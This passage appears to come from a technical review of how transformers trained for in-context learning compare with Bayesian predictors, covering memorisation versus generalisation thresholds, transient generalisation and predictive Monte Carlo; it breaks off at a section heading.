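The earlier bound on the extra log loss from not knowing the latent still applies here, because it does not require the latent to have produced the data. With two equally likely coins, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the better coin by at most 1 bit. Over 1,000 fair flips, always predicting 0.6 gives a log loss about 29 bits higher than predicting 0.5, and the mixture can add at most 1 bit to that. There is no such bound for squared error. In the regression experiments of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, the mixture's squared error averaged over the first 100 examples was about three times that of the best latent, even though the bound on log loss held.

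Feder and Urbanke ran a similar test on trained networks, with a coin of bias 0.4. For the prior with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior settles on 0.2, and the baseline's regret approaches 0.151 bits per flip. The network trained on that prior had a regret of 0.130 bits after 256 flips, only roughly matching the baseline. This is one of the cases where training gives little guidance, because neither of the prior's coins is at all likely to produce 40% heads over hundreds of flips. The network trained on the uniform prior, which includes 0.4, had a regret of 0.0028 bits, the same as its baseline.

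For the fair coin, widening the prior to allow every bias from 0.2 to 0.8 would solve the problem. For more complicated models, filling in the gaps between latents isn't enough. To guarantee that the posterior concentrates as fast as it would under a correct model, the set of distributions generally has to include all mixtures of its members, which is rarely practical. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) instead uses the context to convey the prior. Its transformer is given several datasets that share a prior and then makes predictions for a new dataset. It matched Bayesian predictors that had been given the right prior, including for some priors outside the range used in training.

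### Permuted labels

Feder and Urbanke also derived four predictions for their Markov sources and tested them on trained transformers. A match is evidence against only those rival predictors that would have behaved differently, so researchers need to examine the rivals as carefully as the numerical results.

The first test uses the product source with a known encoding, in which each symbol stands for a pair of coordinates. The test sequences come from the same kind of source, but a random permutation, fixed throughout each sequence, relabels the symbols. Neither predictor receives any information about the permutation, so both still map each symbol to the pair it stood for in training, and the resulting coordinates are no longer independent.

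The baseline can only fit two separate chains. With unlimited data, it would learn how each apparent coordinate depends on its own previous value, and it would miss everything else. Write $A$ and $B$ for the current apparent coordinates, and $A'$ and $B'$ for the next ones. The limit of the baseline's regret is then

$$\big[H(A' \mid A) + H(B' \mid B)\big] - H(A', B' \mid A, B)$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty in bits. In the harder of the two settings, where both coordinates have depth 4, the first two terms add up to 5.345 bits and the third is 3.108, so the predicted limit is 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the baseline's regret was 2.299 bits and that of the two-layer network was 2.309. The baseline is slightly above the limit because its context is finite.

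The agreement is weaker in shorter contexts. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits higher than the baseline's. For two four-layer networks, the difference was about 0.06 bits.

Many predictors would pass this test, because any method that fits two separate chains and eventually learns their transition frequencies has the same limit, whatever its prior. The test can detect a network that does not keep the coordinates separate. A uniform guess over the 64 symbols would have a regret of about 2.89 bits, well above the measured value. At depth 1, however, the result hardly distinguishes the network from a predictor that has learned nothing. The predicted limit there is 0.966 bits. The network's regret was 1.040, which looks like an equally good match to the baseline's 1.039, but a uniform guess would have about 1.045.

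### A change in mid-sequence

In the second test, the labels keep their usual meaning, but after 256 symbols the source replaces the transition matrix of one or both coordinates. The baseline assumes that the source never changes, so it keeps combining old and new observations.

For the baseline, changing both matrices adds exactly twice as much regret as changing one, because the KL divergence between two product distributions is the sum of the divergences for the two coordinates. Let $r_u$ be the regret from a coordinate whose matrix stays the same and $r_c$ the regret from one whose matrix changes. The total regret is $2r_u$ with no change, $r_u + r_c$ with one and $2r_c$ with two, so each change adds $r_c - r_u$.

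The next table gives the regret in bits after 1,024 symbols at depth 4.

| Test source | Baseline | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One new matrix | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new matrices | 0.417 | 0.416 |

One new matrix added 0.173 bits to the network's regret. Doubling this predicts 0.345 bits for two new matrices, and the measured value was 0.350. The difference is well below its standard error of 0.011 bits.

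The 0.345 figure comes from the network's own result for one change, so the test checks only the factor of two. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling, however fast or slowly it adapted. The absolute values in the table are harder to match. A predictor that gave more weight to recent symbols would adapt faster than the baseline, and one that relied too heavily on early observations would adapt more slowly. The network's regret stayed close to the baseline's throughout the adaptation, which is better evidence than the doubling that the network weights old and new observations similarly to the baseline.

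### A symbol seen for the first time

The other two tests use sequences from the training family and examine predictions at particular positions. One examines the prediction made right after a symbol appears for the first time, when the context contains no example of what follows it.

In the shared-base source, the baseline can infer the rows' common distribution from what has followed other symbols and use it to predict what follows a new one. In the uniform-base source, the correct prediction after a new symbol is exactly uniform. A network that has learned its source should therefore use the rest of the context when the base is shared and ignore it when the base is uniform.

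For the shared-base source, two eight-layer networks were within 0.015 bits of the baseline in all twelve combinations of depth and context length. For the uniform-base source, a two-layer network's loss exceeded that of the uniform prediction by at most 0.0005 bits.

The natural alternative is a predictor that counts how often each symbol has occurred, which Feder and Urbanke included in their comparison. On the shared-base source, its loss was often close to the baseline's. After 4 symbols, the two were within about 0.007 bits of each other at every depth. Counting fails in long contexts at large depths, where symbol frequencies no longer estimate the common distribution well. After 64 symbols at depth 8, its loss was 0.211 bits above the baseline's, with a standard error of 0.049, compared with 0.012 and 0.007 bits above for the two networks. Only 57 of the 256 test sequences had a new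 symbol at that position, so the estimate is imprecise, but the difference between counting and the networks is clear. Results on the uniform-base source rule out counting more decisively, because it added between 0.07 and 0.41 bits to the loss there.

### When copying starts to help

When a symbol recurs, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This helps when the shared-base source has depth greater than 0, because the rows differ and the earlier continuation is useful evidence. At depth 0, all the rows are identical, so the order of the symbols carries no information and looking for patterns in it can only add errors.

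Feder and Urbanke measured how much the baseline gains from symbol order by comparing it with a second Bayesian predictor that uses only symbol frequencies. To measure the same gain for the network, they trained a twin from the same initial weights on the same sequences, but with all the symbols after the first shuffled. The twin could learn frequencies but not which symbol tends to follow which. Comparing the two networks on the same ordered sequences shows how much the original network gains from order.

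| Depth | Symbols seen | Baseline's gain (bits) | Network's gain, two runs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −0.064 | −0.085, −0.086 |
| 0 | 32 | −0.031 | −0.067, −0.061 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.060 | 0.054, 0.060 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.062 | 0.055, 0.057 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.079 | 0.084, 0.085 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.183 | 0.184, 0.181 |

After 64 symbols at depth 3, the baseline gained 0.262 bits and the network in the first run gained 0.263. The standard errors are about 0.03 bits, so such close agreement is partly luck. At depths 2 and 3, the network's average gain was positive from the second symbol onwards. At depth 0 its gain was negative, as predicted, but after 32 symbols its loss from allowing for order was about twice the baseline's. The network adjusted more slowly than the baseline to data in which order did not matter.

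An ordinary transition counter would probably reproduce the signs in this table, because it would also gain from order at depth 3 and lose at depth 0. The sizes of the gains are harder to reproduce, because they depend on how much weight a predictor gives to a single earlier continuation, and the prior determines the right weight.

Even a match in size does not show what computation the network performs. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge this, and Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give an example for Gaussian process regression. They construct a transformer whose layers use gradient descent to approximate the posterior predictive mean and variance, then convert these into probabilities for a set of bins. With enough layers and fine enough bins, its predictions come close to the exact ones, although it never lists latents or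 assigns them posterior weights.

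## Finding out which prior the network has adopted

The comparisons so far used a baseline built on the network's training prior. For a network trained on a finite pool of latents, an experimenter can also compare its predictions with those of the memorising predictor, whose prior is the pool, and the generalising predictor, whose prior is the wider distribution. The closer match suggests which prior the network has adopted.

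In the earlier one-dimensional regression example, the pool contained the weights −1 and 1, and the output at $x = 1$ was 0.5. The memorising estimate was 0.964 and the generalising estimate was 0.4. If a network trained on that pool estimated 0.95, it would be using the pool as its prior, at least in this context. An estimate of 0.41 would be harder to explain, because the training data used only weights from the pool, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

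Experimenters test the network on two sets of sequences. One set uses latents from the pool with new inputs and noise, and the memorising predictor is optimal on it. The other uses new latents from the wider distribution, where the generalising predictor is optimal.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023, using the 8-dimensional regression problems described earlier with pools of up to $2^{20}$ vectors, about a million. In the basic setup, they trained each eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences. They then measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each Bayesian predictor.

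With up to about 64 vectors in the pool, the networks matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on vectors from the pool and poorly on new ones. With larger pools, they moved towards the generalising predictor, which is ridge regression here. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the pool grows, because a larger pool resembles the normal distribution more closely. But the networks got close to ridge regression at much smaller pool sizes, where the memorising predictor still did much worse on new vectors.

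The change was gradual when the amount of training was fixed. The threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues kept the pool the same and increased the batch size from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 sequences. The extra data moved the networks away from ridge regression for pools of $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ vectors and closer to it for pools of $2^{15}$ or more, so the task-diversity threshold lay between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) vectors. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same result. Too little data on individual vectors is unlikely to explain this, because even the basic setup provides about 3,900 training sequences per vector for a pool of 32,768.

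The threshold doubled each time the dimension doubled, to roughly $2^{15}$ in 16 dimensions and $2^{16}$ in 32. It therefore grew much more slowly than the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which rises exponentially with the dimension. With $2^{20}$ vectors in the pool, the networks were about equally close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the memorising predictor was further from it in higher dimensions.

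Raventós and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, consistently lowered the threshold, though above the threshold it left the networks somewhat further from ridge regression. Increasing the embedding size from 128 to 1,024 had no visible effect. They suspect that training favours some solutions over others in a way that resembles weight decay. Capacity may still matter in other parts of the network, since Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised larger pools.

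A network might also store the pool imprecisely, as a set of blurred points. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the prior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, each with variance 0.25. The estimate after the output 0.5 is then 0.63, which lies between the memorising and generalising estimates. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor of this kind for their pools and chose the amount of blurring that gave the lowest error on new vectors. The transformers had an even lower error, so blurred memory alone doesn't account for their performance.

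### Placing a network between the two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the comparison to urn, linear regression and classification tasks. In the classification task, the context lists noisy items with their labels, and the network has to label a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor ignores the context and uses the labels of the items in the pool. The generalising predictor copies labels from the most similar items in the context. The pools contained 4 to 4,096 latents.

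They summarised each network by a relative distance. Let $h$ be the network, $G$ the generalising predictor, $M$ the memorising predictor and $d$ a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. Then

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

The relative distance is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. For example, if the generalising predictor gives 0.4 and the memorising one gives 0.964, a network estimate of 0.6 is 0.2 from the first and 0.364 from the second, so the relative distance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.364) ≈ 0.35.

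Under squared error, the relative distance equals the position of the network's projection onto the straight line between the two predictions. Any error at right angles to that line cancels, so a value of 0.5 can mean that the network is halfway between the predictors or very far from both. A researcher therefore needs the absolute distances as well.

Two reference predictors may also be too few. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) used four for Markov chains. Two are based on the pool and two on only the wider distribution, and within each pair one uses single-symbol frequencies and the other uses transitions. Early in training, networks at nearly every pool size were closest to the predictor based on the wider distribution and single-symbol frequencies. A comparison with only the two transition-based predictors would have missed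 this stage.

### Trading loss against complexity

On all three tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that larger pools moved the networks towards the generalising predictor, while longer training on medium-sized pools moved them towards the memorising one. They model the network as a weighted average of the two, in which the memorising predictor has weight $\omega$:

$$h = \omega M + (1-\omega)\,G, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

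$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

The formula for $\eta$ applies Bayes' rule to the predictors, with the training data as the evidence. It gives the log-odds that training favours the memorising predictor over the generalising one.

The first term measures that evidence, where $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's average advantage in training loss and $N$ is the amount of training. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain evidence in proportion to $N$, but networks learn less and less from additional data. If the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, its sum over training grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, and Wurgaft and colleagues use this sum as the effective amount of data.

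The second term is a prior that favours simple predictors. $K_M$ and $K_G$ estimate the length of the shortest program for each predictor. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression tools and used the smallest compressed size. The memorising predictor must store the whole pool, so its complexity rises with the pool size.

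Only three parameters come from fitting the model to the networks: $\alpha$ sets how quickly learning slows down, $\beta$ how strongly complexity counts, and $\gamma$ the scale of the evidence. As an invented example, suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.02$ and the complexity term is 5. After 10,000 units of training, $\eta$ is 2 − 5 = −3, and the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.05. After 62,500 units, the two terms are equal and the weight is 0.5, and after 250,000 units it is 0.99.

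Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters separately for each of 72 combinations of task and settings, each with 11 training runs. They used 80% of the pool sizes and training times for fitting and the rest for testing. Comparing the model's predictions with the networks' gave a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns, and a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification. The fitted weight $\omega$ correlated with the relative distance at 0.98 or more in all three tasks. Fixing $\alpha$ made memorisation much too fast, and removing $\beta$ made the complexity penalty much too strong.

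An $R^2$ of 0.97 is easier to reach than it looks, because both predictors, and any average of them, come close to the true function once the context is long enough. The correlation with relative distance is better evidence, though a high correlation is easier to reach when many networks have a relative distance near 0 or 1, as they do here. For classification with 16-dimensional items, Wurgaft and colleagues also adjusted the complexity estimate, multiplying the size of the generalising program by five because the model otherwise gave the memorising predictor too little weight for small pools. They exclude the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network well.

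### Transient generalisation

With a medium-sized pool, a network can first come close to the generalising predictor and later turn into a memoriser. Its error on new latents falls and then rises again, even though its training loss keeps improving. Researchers call this transient generalisation. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the simpler predictor is ahead at first because there is little evidence against it, and the memorising predictor's lower loss outweighs its complexity later. The two weights are equal when $\eta = 0$, which happens at

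$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The model predicts that $N^*$ grows faster than the pool size. In the invented example, suppose doubling the pool raises the complexity term from 5 to 7 and lowers $\gamma\,\Delta L$ from 0.02 to 0.016. The crossover then roughly triples, from 62,500 to about 191,000 units of training. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this faster growth on urns.

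A second account comes from Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. As Wurgaft and colleagues describe it, their account also trades loss against complexity but takes its measure of complexity from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. In that theory, the log-odds after $n$ training samples are roughly

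$$n\,\Delta L - (\lambda_M - \lambda_G)\log n$$

where $\lambda$ is smaller for solutions that occupy a larger region of the weight space. The first term grows faster, so the solution with the lower loss wins eventually. This measure of complexity depends on the architecture, which makes it more realistic than the length of a compressed program. It is also harder to calculate for an idealised predictor, and for this reason Wurgaft and colleagues consider the account qualitative.

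*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains transience without invoking competition between two solutions. It studies kernel regression, which predicts from a new context's similarity to the training contexts and learns no features. As the number of training contexts grows, kernel regression learns its target, the memorising predictor, in order of polynomial degree, starting with the lowest. The low-degree part of that predictor is close to ridge regression, so the kernel method generalises before it memorises.

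The one-dimensional pool shows why. At $x = 1$, the memorising estimate after an output $y$ is $\tanh(4y)$, which is 0.964 for $y = 0.5$. On data from the pool, the best-fitting straight line through the origin for this curve is $0.8y$, which is exactly the ridge estimate and gives 0.4 for the same output. The slope of the line depends only on the pool's mean and variance, which are the same as those of a standard normal distribution. The fourth moments differ (1 for the pool and 3 for the normal distribution), but they affect only the higher-degree terms.

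Turnbull and Simon's theory matched kernel experiments with up to 50,000 training contexts, but in the theory memorisation takes far more data than that. In their transformer experiments, removing the pool's higher-order statistics while keeping the number of latents the same substantially delayed memorisation. They conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the pool resembles a normal distribution, not on how many latents it contains. The result doesn't rule out the other accounts, because removing those statistics may also reduce the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, $\Delta L$, and a smaller $\Delta L$ also delays the crossover in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.

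### Does longer training lead back to memorising?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues argue, in an appendix they call a refutation, that networks above the threshold also drift slowly towards the memorising predictor.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Raventós and colleagues measured the absolute distance from ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured the relative distance. A network can approach both predictors at once if its other errors shrink. The invented numbers below are squared distances, scaled so that the two predictors are 1 apart.

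| Stage | Other errors | Distance from generalising | Distance from memorising | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Later | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Wurgaft and colleagues report this pattern for regression with pools of 256 and 512 vectors. Both absolute distances fell during 100,000 training steps while the relative distance rose. They expect the distance from ridge regression to start growing eventually, as it did for a pool of 64.

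However, these pools are far smaller than the original experiment's threshold of at least 16,384 vectors. In that experiment, additional data also moved networks with medium-sized pools towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues count a pool as above the threshold if the network still generalises after 100,000 steps. Their largest pool had 4,096 vectors. Their noise variance was about an eighth of the original and their networks were smaller, so the threshold could be lower in their setup, but they haven't tested the original claim under the original conditions.

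Their long runs on urns are stronger evidence that generalisation can be slow to disappear. They trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million, and both eventually crossed over to memorising, though later than the model predicted. These runs used a gradually falling learning rate. With a constant one, the move towards memorising can stop partway, and in regression even the length of the initial warm-up affected whether it continued. A network that stays near the generalising predictor may therefore have got stuck.

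Gibson and colleagues suggest that both sides could be right, for different pool sizes. Their Markov-chain experiments have two thresholds. Below the lower one, a network memorises without first learning to generalise from transitions. Between the two, it generalises for a time and then memorises. This period lengthens roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2^*$ the upper threshold, so halving the distance to the upper threshold makes generalisation last about four times as long. They hypothesise that above $K_2^*$ the network generalises indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains. This is an extrapolation, since no finite experiment could confirm it. On this account, the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ in the original result may be the pool size above which networks had not begun to return to memorising by the end of training.

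Theories of linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention mechanism, also predict a threshold. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new latents rises during training if the pool is small and falls steadily if it is large. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on a result by Lu and colleagues, who found a transition where the number of training latents equals the dimension. In 8 dimensions that would be 8 latents, about two thousand times fewer than at the threshold Raventós and colleagues observed. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot express the memorising predictor, so these theories can't establish whether an ordinary transformer would return to that predictor.

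### Is the generalising predictor Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues used "non-Bayesian" in their title because their networks departed from the Bayesian predictor for the actual training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether this behaviour counts as non-Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a normal prior, and a learner that prefers simple solutions and learns inefficiently from data can rationally choose it over the memorising predictor.

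This dispute is partly about terminology, since Raventós and colleagues also describe ridge regression as the Bayesian estimator for the wider distribution, and their claim concerns only the pool. The more important question is whether a simplicity bias explains the networks' behaviour or merely redescribes it. With enough freedom to choose a prior over predictors, almost any behaviour would count as Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues' version rules out some behaviour because the same three parameters have to fit many pool sizes and training times, including ones they held out.

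Their model is also not fully Bayesian within a context. The weight $\omega$ depends on the pool and the amount of training, but stays the same as examples arrive. A learner unsure which of the two priors was right would update that weight with every example. Suppose the two priors start with equal weight in the one-dimensional problem, and ten examples at $x = 1$ have an average output of 0.5. The memorising estimate is almost exactly 1 and the generalising estimate is 0.49, so with fixed weights the weighted average of the estimates is 0.74. Updating the weights reduces the pool's share to about 0.02, because neither −1 nor 1 fits the data, and brings the weighted average to 0.50.

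Sequences from new latents would distinguish these two possibilities most clearly. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested their model only on sequences from the pool, and they call extending it to new latents an important next step.

Some networks predict well on tasks that even a continuous training prior rules out. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, drew 10-dimensional regression vectors from a cap of a sphere, which contains all directions within a given angle of a fixed one. A Bayesian predictor with this prior gives no weight to vectors outside the cap, however many examples it is given. Without noise, networks trained on caps of about 120 degrees or more did well on the whole sphere. With a noise variance of 0.25, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

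Those caps cover more of the sphere than their angles suggest. In 10 dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere and one of 135 degrees more than 99%. The networks still had to predict for directions up to 60 degrees from anything in training. Goddard and colleagues also found some generalisation for caps of only 45 degrees, which cover less than 1% of the sphere. Their Bayesian reference uses the vector in the cap that is closest to the true vector. This overstates the Bayesian error somewhat, because a posterior mean can lie inside the sphere and closer to the true vector. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce the networks' predictions.

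### Equal predictions, different posteriors

So far, the evidence about a network's prior has come from comparing predictions, but two different posteriors can give the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional regression and a single example, $x = (1, 1)$ with output 1. They compare a normal prior with a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which each weight is either close to zero or drawn from a broad distribution. The normal prior gives a posterior with one peak at weights (0.5, 0.5). Under the spike-and-slab prior, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but the example doesn't determine which, so the posterior mean is again (0.5, 0.5).

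At the new input $(1, -1)$, both posteriors therefore predict a mean of 0. Under the normal prior, the output is likely to be near 0, while under the spike-and-slab prior it is likely to be near 1 or −1. Comparing the full distributions would reveal the difference here, but it fails for coins and urns, where the next-draw probabilities are just the posterior means of the shares. Before any flips, a prior with all its mass on a fair coin and a uniform prior both give heads a probability of 0.5. Their predictions differ once the context contains unequal numbers of heads and tails. The network's predictions for longer continuations of the same context therefore contain the information about the posterior.

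Predictive Monte Carlo, a technique from Bayesian statistics that Aswadi and colleagues apply to transformers, collects this information by letting the network write the continuations:

1. Give the network a context, or an empty one to study its prior.
2. Draw the next observation from the network's own predictive distribution, add it to the context, and repeat many times.
3. Estimate the latent from the completed sequence, for example as the share of heads. This is one sample from the network's implicit posterior, or from its implicit prior if the context was empty.
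4. Start again from the original context to obtain further samples.

The method relies on de Finetti's theorem, which implies that the long-run frequency of heads in an infinite exchangeable sequence is the latent bias. Take a coin with a uniform prior and a context of 5 heads and 27 tails. The predicted probability of heads is 6/34, or 0.18. If the network generates a head, the probability rises to 7/35, or 0.20. Different continuations therefore settle at different frequencies, and the distribution of those frequencies is the posterior. Aswadi and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips from a transformer trained with this prior, and both the recovered prior and the recovered posterior closely followed the exact ones. With continuations of this length, a perfect predictor would produce a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with the exact 0.064, so stopping after 450 flips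 introduces little error here.

### What the continuations revealed

Aswadi and colleagues then trained transformers on urns, linear regression and Markov chains, with the latents for each task drawn from a finite pool. The regression networks had to predict full distributions over 256 bins, because a network that outputs only a mean cannot generate continuations. With 8 latents in the pool (4 for Markov chains), the recovered prior matched the pool. For contexts generated from the pool, the recovered posterior matched the memorising posterior, though less closely for Markov chains.

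The recovered posteriors showed both the task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation. As the pool grew, they moved from the memorising posterior to the generalising one. With 32 latents in the urn and regression tasks, and 8 in the Markov task, they approached the generalising posterior first during training and the memorising one later. For urns, the recovered posteriors also showed a transition after 16 draws as the pool grew, which the prediction comparison had missed because the networks' predictions showed none. The recovered priors were less informative for large pools, because a large pool is hard to distinguish from the wider distribution.

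In regression with 8 latents, contexts from outside the pool gave samples that matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the network may really have a different posterior there, or that its predictions may break the conditions under which the method is valid. A third possibility is that the continuations were too short. The completed sequence has 64 examples, including the 8 from the original context. Even if the network continued exactly according to one latent from the pool, the estimate would lie about an eighth of the way from that latent towards the one that generated the context. The original context made up only about 6% of the completed sequence for urns and 2% for Markov chains, where Aswadi and colleagues found no such mismatch in either case.

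Short continuations probably also contribute to the looser match for Markov chains. With 10 symbols and 400 generated steps, each row of the transition matrix gets about 40 observations. The estimator adds one to each of the row's ten counts, so a true probability of 0.5 becomes 0.42 on average. Aswadi and colleagues point to the large number of unknown probabilities and the small size of the network, and note that their reference posteriors omit the evidence from the first symbol.

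The validity conditions are harder to deal with. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian predictor's next prediction equals its current one on average. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads after heads, heads, tails is 0.60. It rises to 0.67 after another head and falls to 0.50 after a tail, and the average weighted by the probabilities of those outcomes is still 0.60. If a network's predictions drift systematically as it generates data, the continuations may not give samples from any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues did not check their networks for this drift. They report that TabPFN, a PFN for tables of data, fails the no-drift condition, and that tests of a weaker condition remain inconclusive because they need so many samples. Their own experiments rely on agreement with a known posterior, which is good evidence where it occurs but doesn't help in contexts where the samples match neither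 reference.

Errors from short continuations are easier to control. An experimenter can generate continuations of the same length from the exact memorising and generalising predictors, apply the same estimator to them, and compare the results with the network's. Any remaining difference cannot come from the length of the continuations.

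## Telling the network's own errors from the posterior's

Comparing a network with the baseline shows which errors come from the prior and which are the network's own departures from the posterior. Explaining those departures takes further experiments, because too little training, too small a network, an unlucky random seed or an unsuitable architecture can each produce the same gap.

### A procedure for diagnosing a gap

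The experimenter can change one thing at a time and see which change closes the gap:

1. Check the baseline with the tests described earlier, and check that the gap is larger than sampling error.
2. Train for longer. If the gap keeps shrinking, the network was undertrained.
3. Enlarge the network. If the gap shrinks where longer training had stopped helping, the smaller network probably lacked capacity.
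4. Repeat the training with other random seeds. If some runs close the gap, the architecture can represent the right predictions and the optimiser missed them in the other runs.
5. Change the architecture. This is the remaining suspect if the gap survives everything else.

For a network trained on a finite pool of latents, the baseline's prior must be that pool, or longer training may widen the gap.

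Undertraining and lack of capacity are easy to confuse. On the shared-base source at depth 0, the four-layer networks of Feder and Urbanke had gaps of 0.0090 and 0.0085 bits after 1,024 symbols. Four times as much training lowered these gaps by less than 0.0002 bits, while eight-layer networks reached 0.0041 and 0.0025 bits. Feder and Urbanke attribute the four-layer networks' lack of improvement to limited capacity. But those networks did all their extra training at the final learning rate, a tenth of the peak, while the eight-layer networks followed a schedule that kept the rate high for longer. The low learning rate may therefore explain some of the lack of improvement. Training a four-layer network from scratch on the longer schedule would show whether it does.

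The context length at which the gap is largest is another clue. In several of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, the gap peaked at an intermediate length, such as 32 symbols for one setting of the product source and 256 for the hidden encoding. They suggest that the right prediction is simplest in short contexts, where it is close to the prior, and in long ones, where it is close to the observed frequencies. At intermediate lengths, it depends on the context in a more complicated way, which a small or undertrained network approximates less well.

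### A network that cannot count

The coin network of Müller and colleagues described earlier, whose prediction stayed the same however many heads it saw, has an error that only a change of architecture can remove. Under a uniform prior, the right prediction after $n$ heads is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which depends on the count, but an attention layer computes a weighted average,

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

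where $v_i$ is the information taken from input $i$ and $s_i$ is its attention score. If every input is a head and nothing marks its position, all the scores equal some $s$ and all the values equal some $v$. The output is then $n e^{s} v / (n e^{s}) = v$, and $n$ has cancelled. The feed-forward layers process each input separately, so identical inputs stay identical and the same cancellation happens in every later layer.

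Training can only change which constant the network predicts for all-heads contexts. If context lengths are uniform between 1 and 100, as in Müller and colleagues' experiments, the constant with the lowest expected loss under a uniform prior is about 0.88.

| Heads seen | Baseline | Best constant | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
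| 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Here the gap is smallest at an intermediate length, the opposite of the pattern in Feder and Urbanke's experiments.

The problem also affects mixed contexts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that attention without positions or a causal mask (which stops each position from attending to later ones) preserves only the proportions of the inputs. Such a network therefore can't distinguish the sequence 10 from 1100. The right prediction is 0.60 after two heads and one tail and 0.66 after 20 heads and 10 tails, but the network must make the same prediction for both. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a task that needs only proportions is unaffected. Predicting the coin comes close to being such a task in long contexts, where the right prediction approaches the observed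 frequency.

### Restoring the count

A start token, which is an extra input at the beginning of every context, solves the problem. Suppose it gets an attention weight of 2, each flip gets a weight of 1, and the start token's value is half heads and half tails. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the average is

$$\frac{2 \cdot \tfrac12 + h}{2 + n} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

which is exactly the Bayesian prediction. The start token's share of the attention is $2/(n+2)$, so it falls from 2/3 after one flip to 1/6 after ten. Under a different prior, later layers could work out $n$ from this share and convert it into the right prediction.

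D'Angelo and colleagues prove a more general version for Markov chains, in which the start token adds a constant to the transition counts. Their trained transformers used this mechanism and matched the exact baseline when the rows of the transition matrix were independent. *Contextual Counting* (2024) found a similar solution in a trained model whose encoder had no positional information. One attention head attended only to the start token and the tokens to be counted, so its output depended on how many of those tokens there were to count.

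Positional information also works. Yehudai and colleagues note that a signal marking the last position is enough, because averaging over $n$ inputs scales that signal by $1/n$.

This explains why Feder and Urbanke's networks match the coin baseline. They are decoder models with a causal mask and a learned embedding for each position. With the causal mask alone, every position in a sequence of heads would average identical inputs, so the output could not depend on the number of tosses. There was apparently no start token either, because the coin network's 116,736 parameters exactly fit a vocabulary of two symbols, so the position embeddings must supply the count. At position $t$, attention can provide the share of heads, $h/t$, and the feed-forward layers can combine it with $t$ to give $(h+1)/(t+2)$.

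Position embeddings limit the coin network to contexts of 256 positions and require it to learn that the order of the flips doesn't matter. Müller and colleagues' architecture has this order invariance built in, and adding a start token would preserve it.

### Contexts longer than those in training

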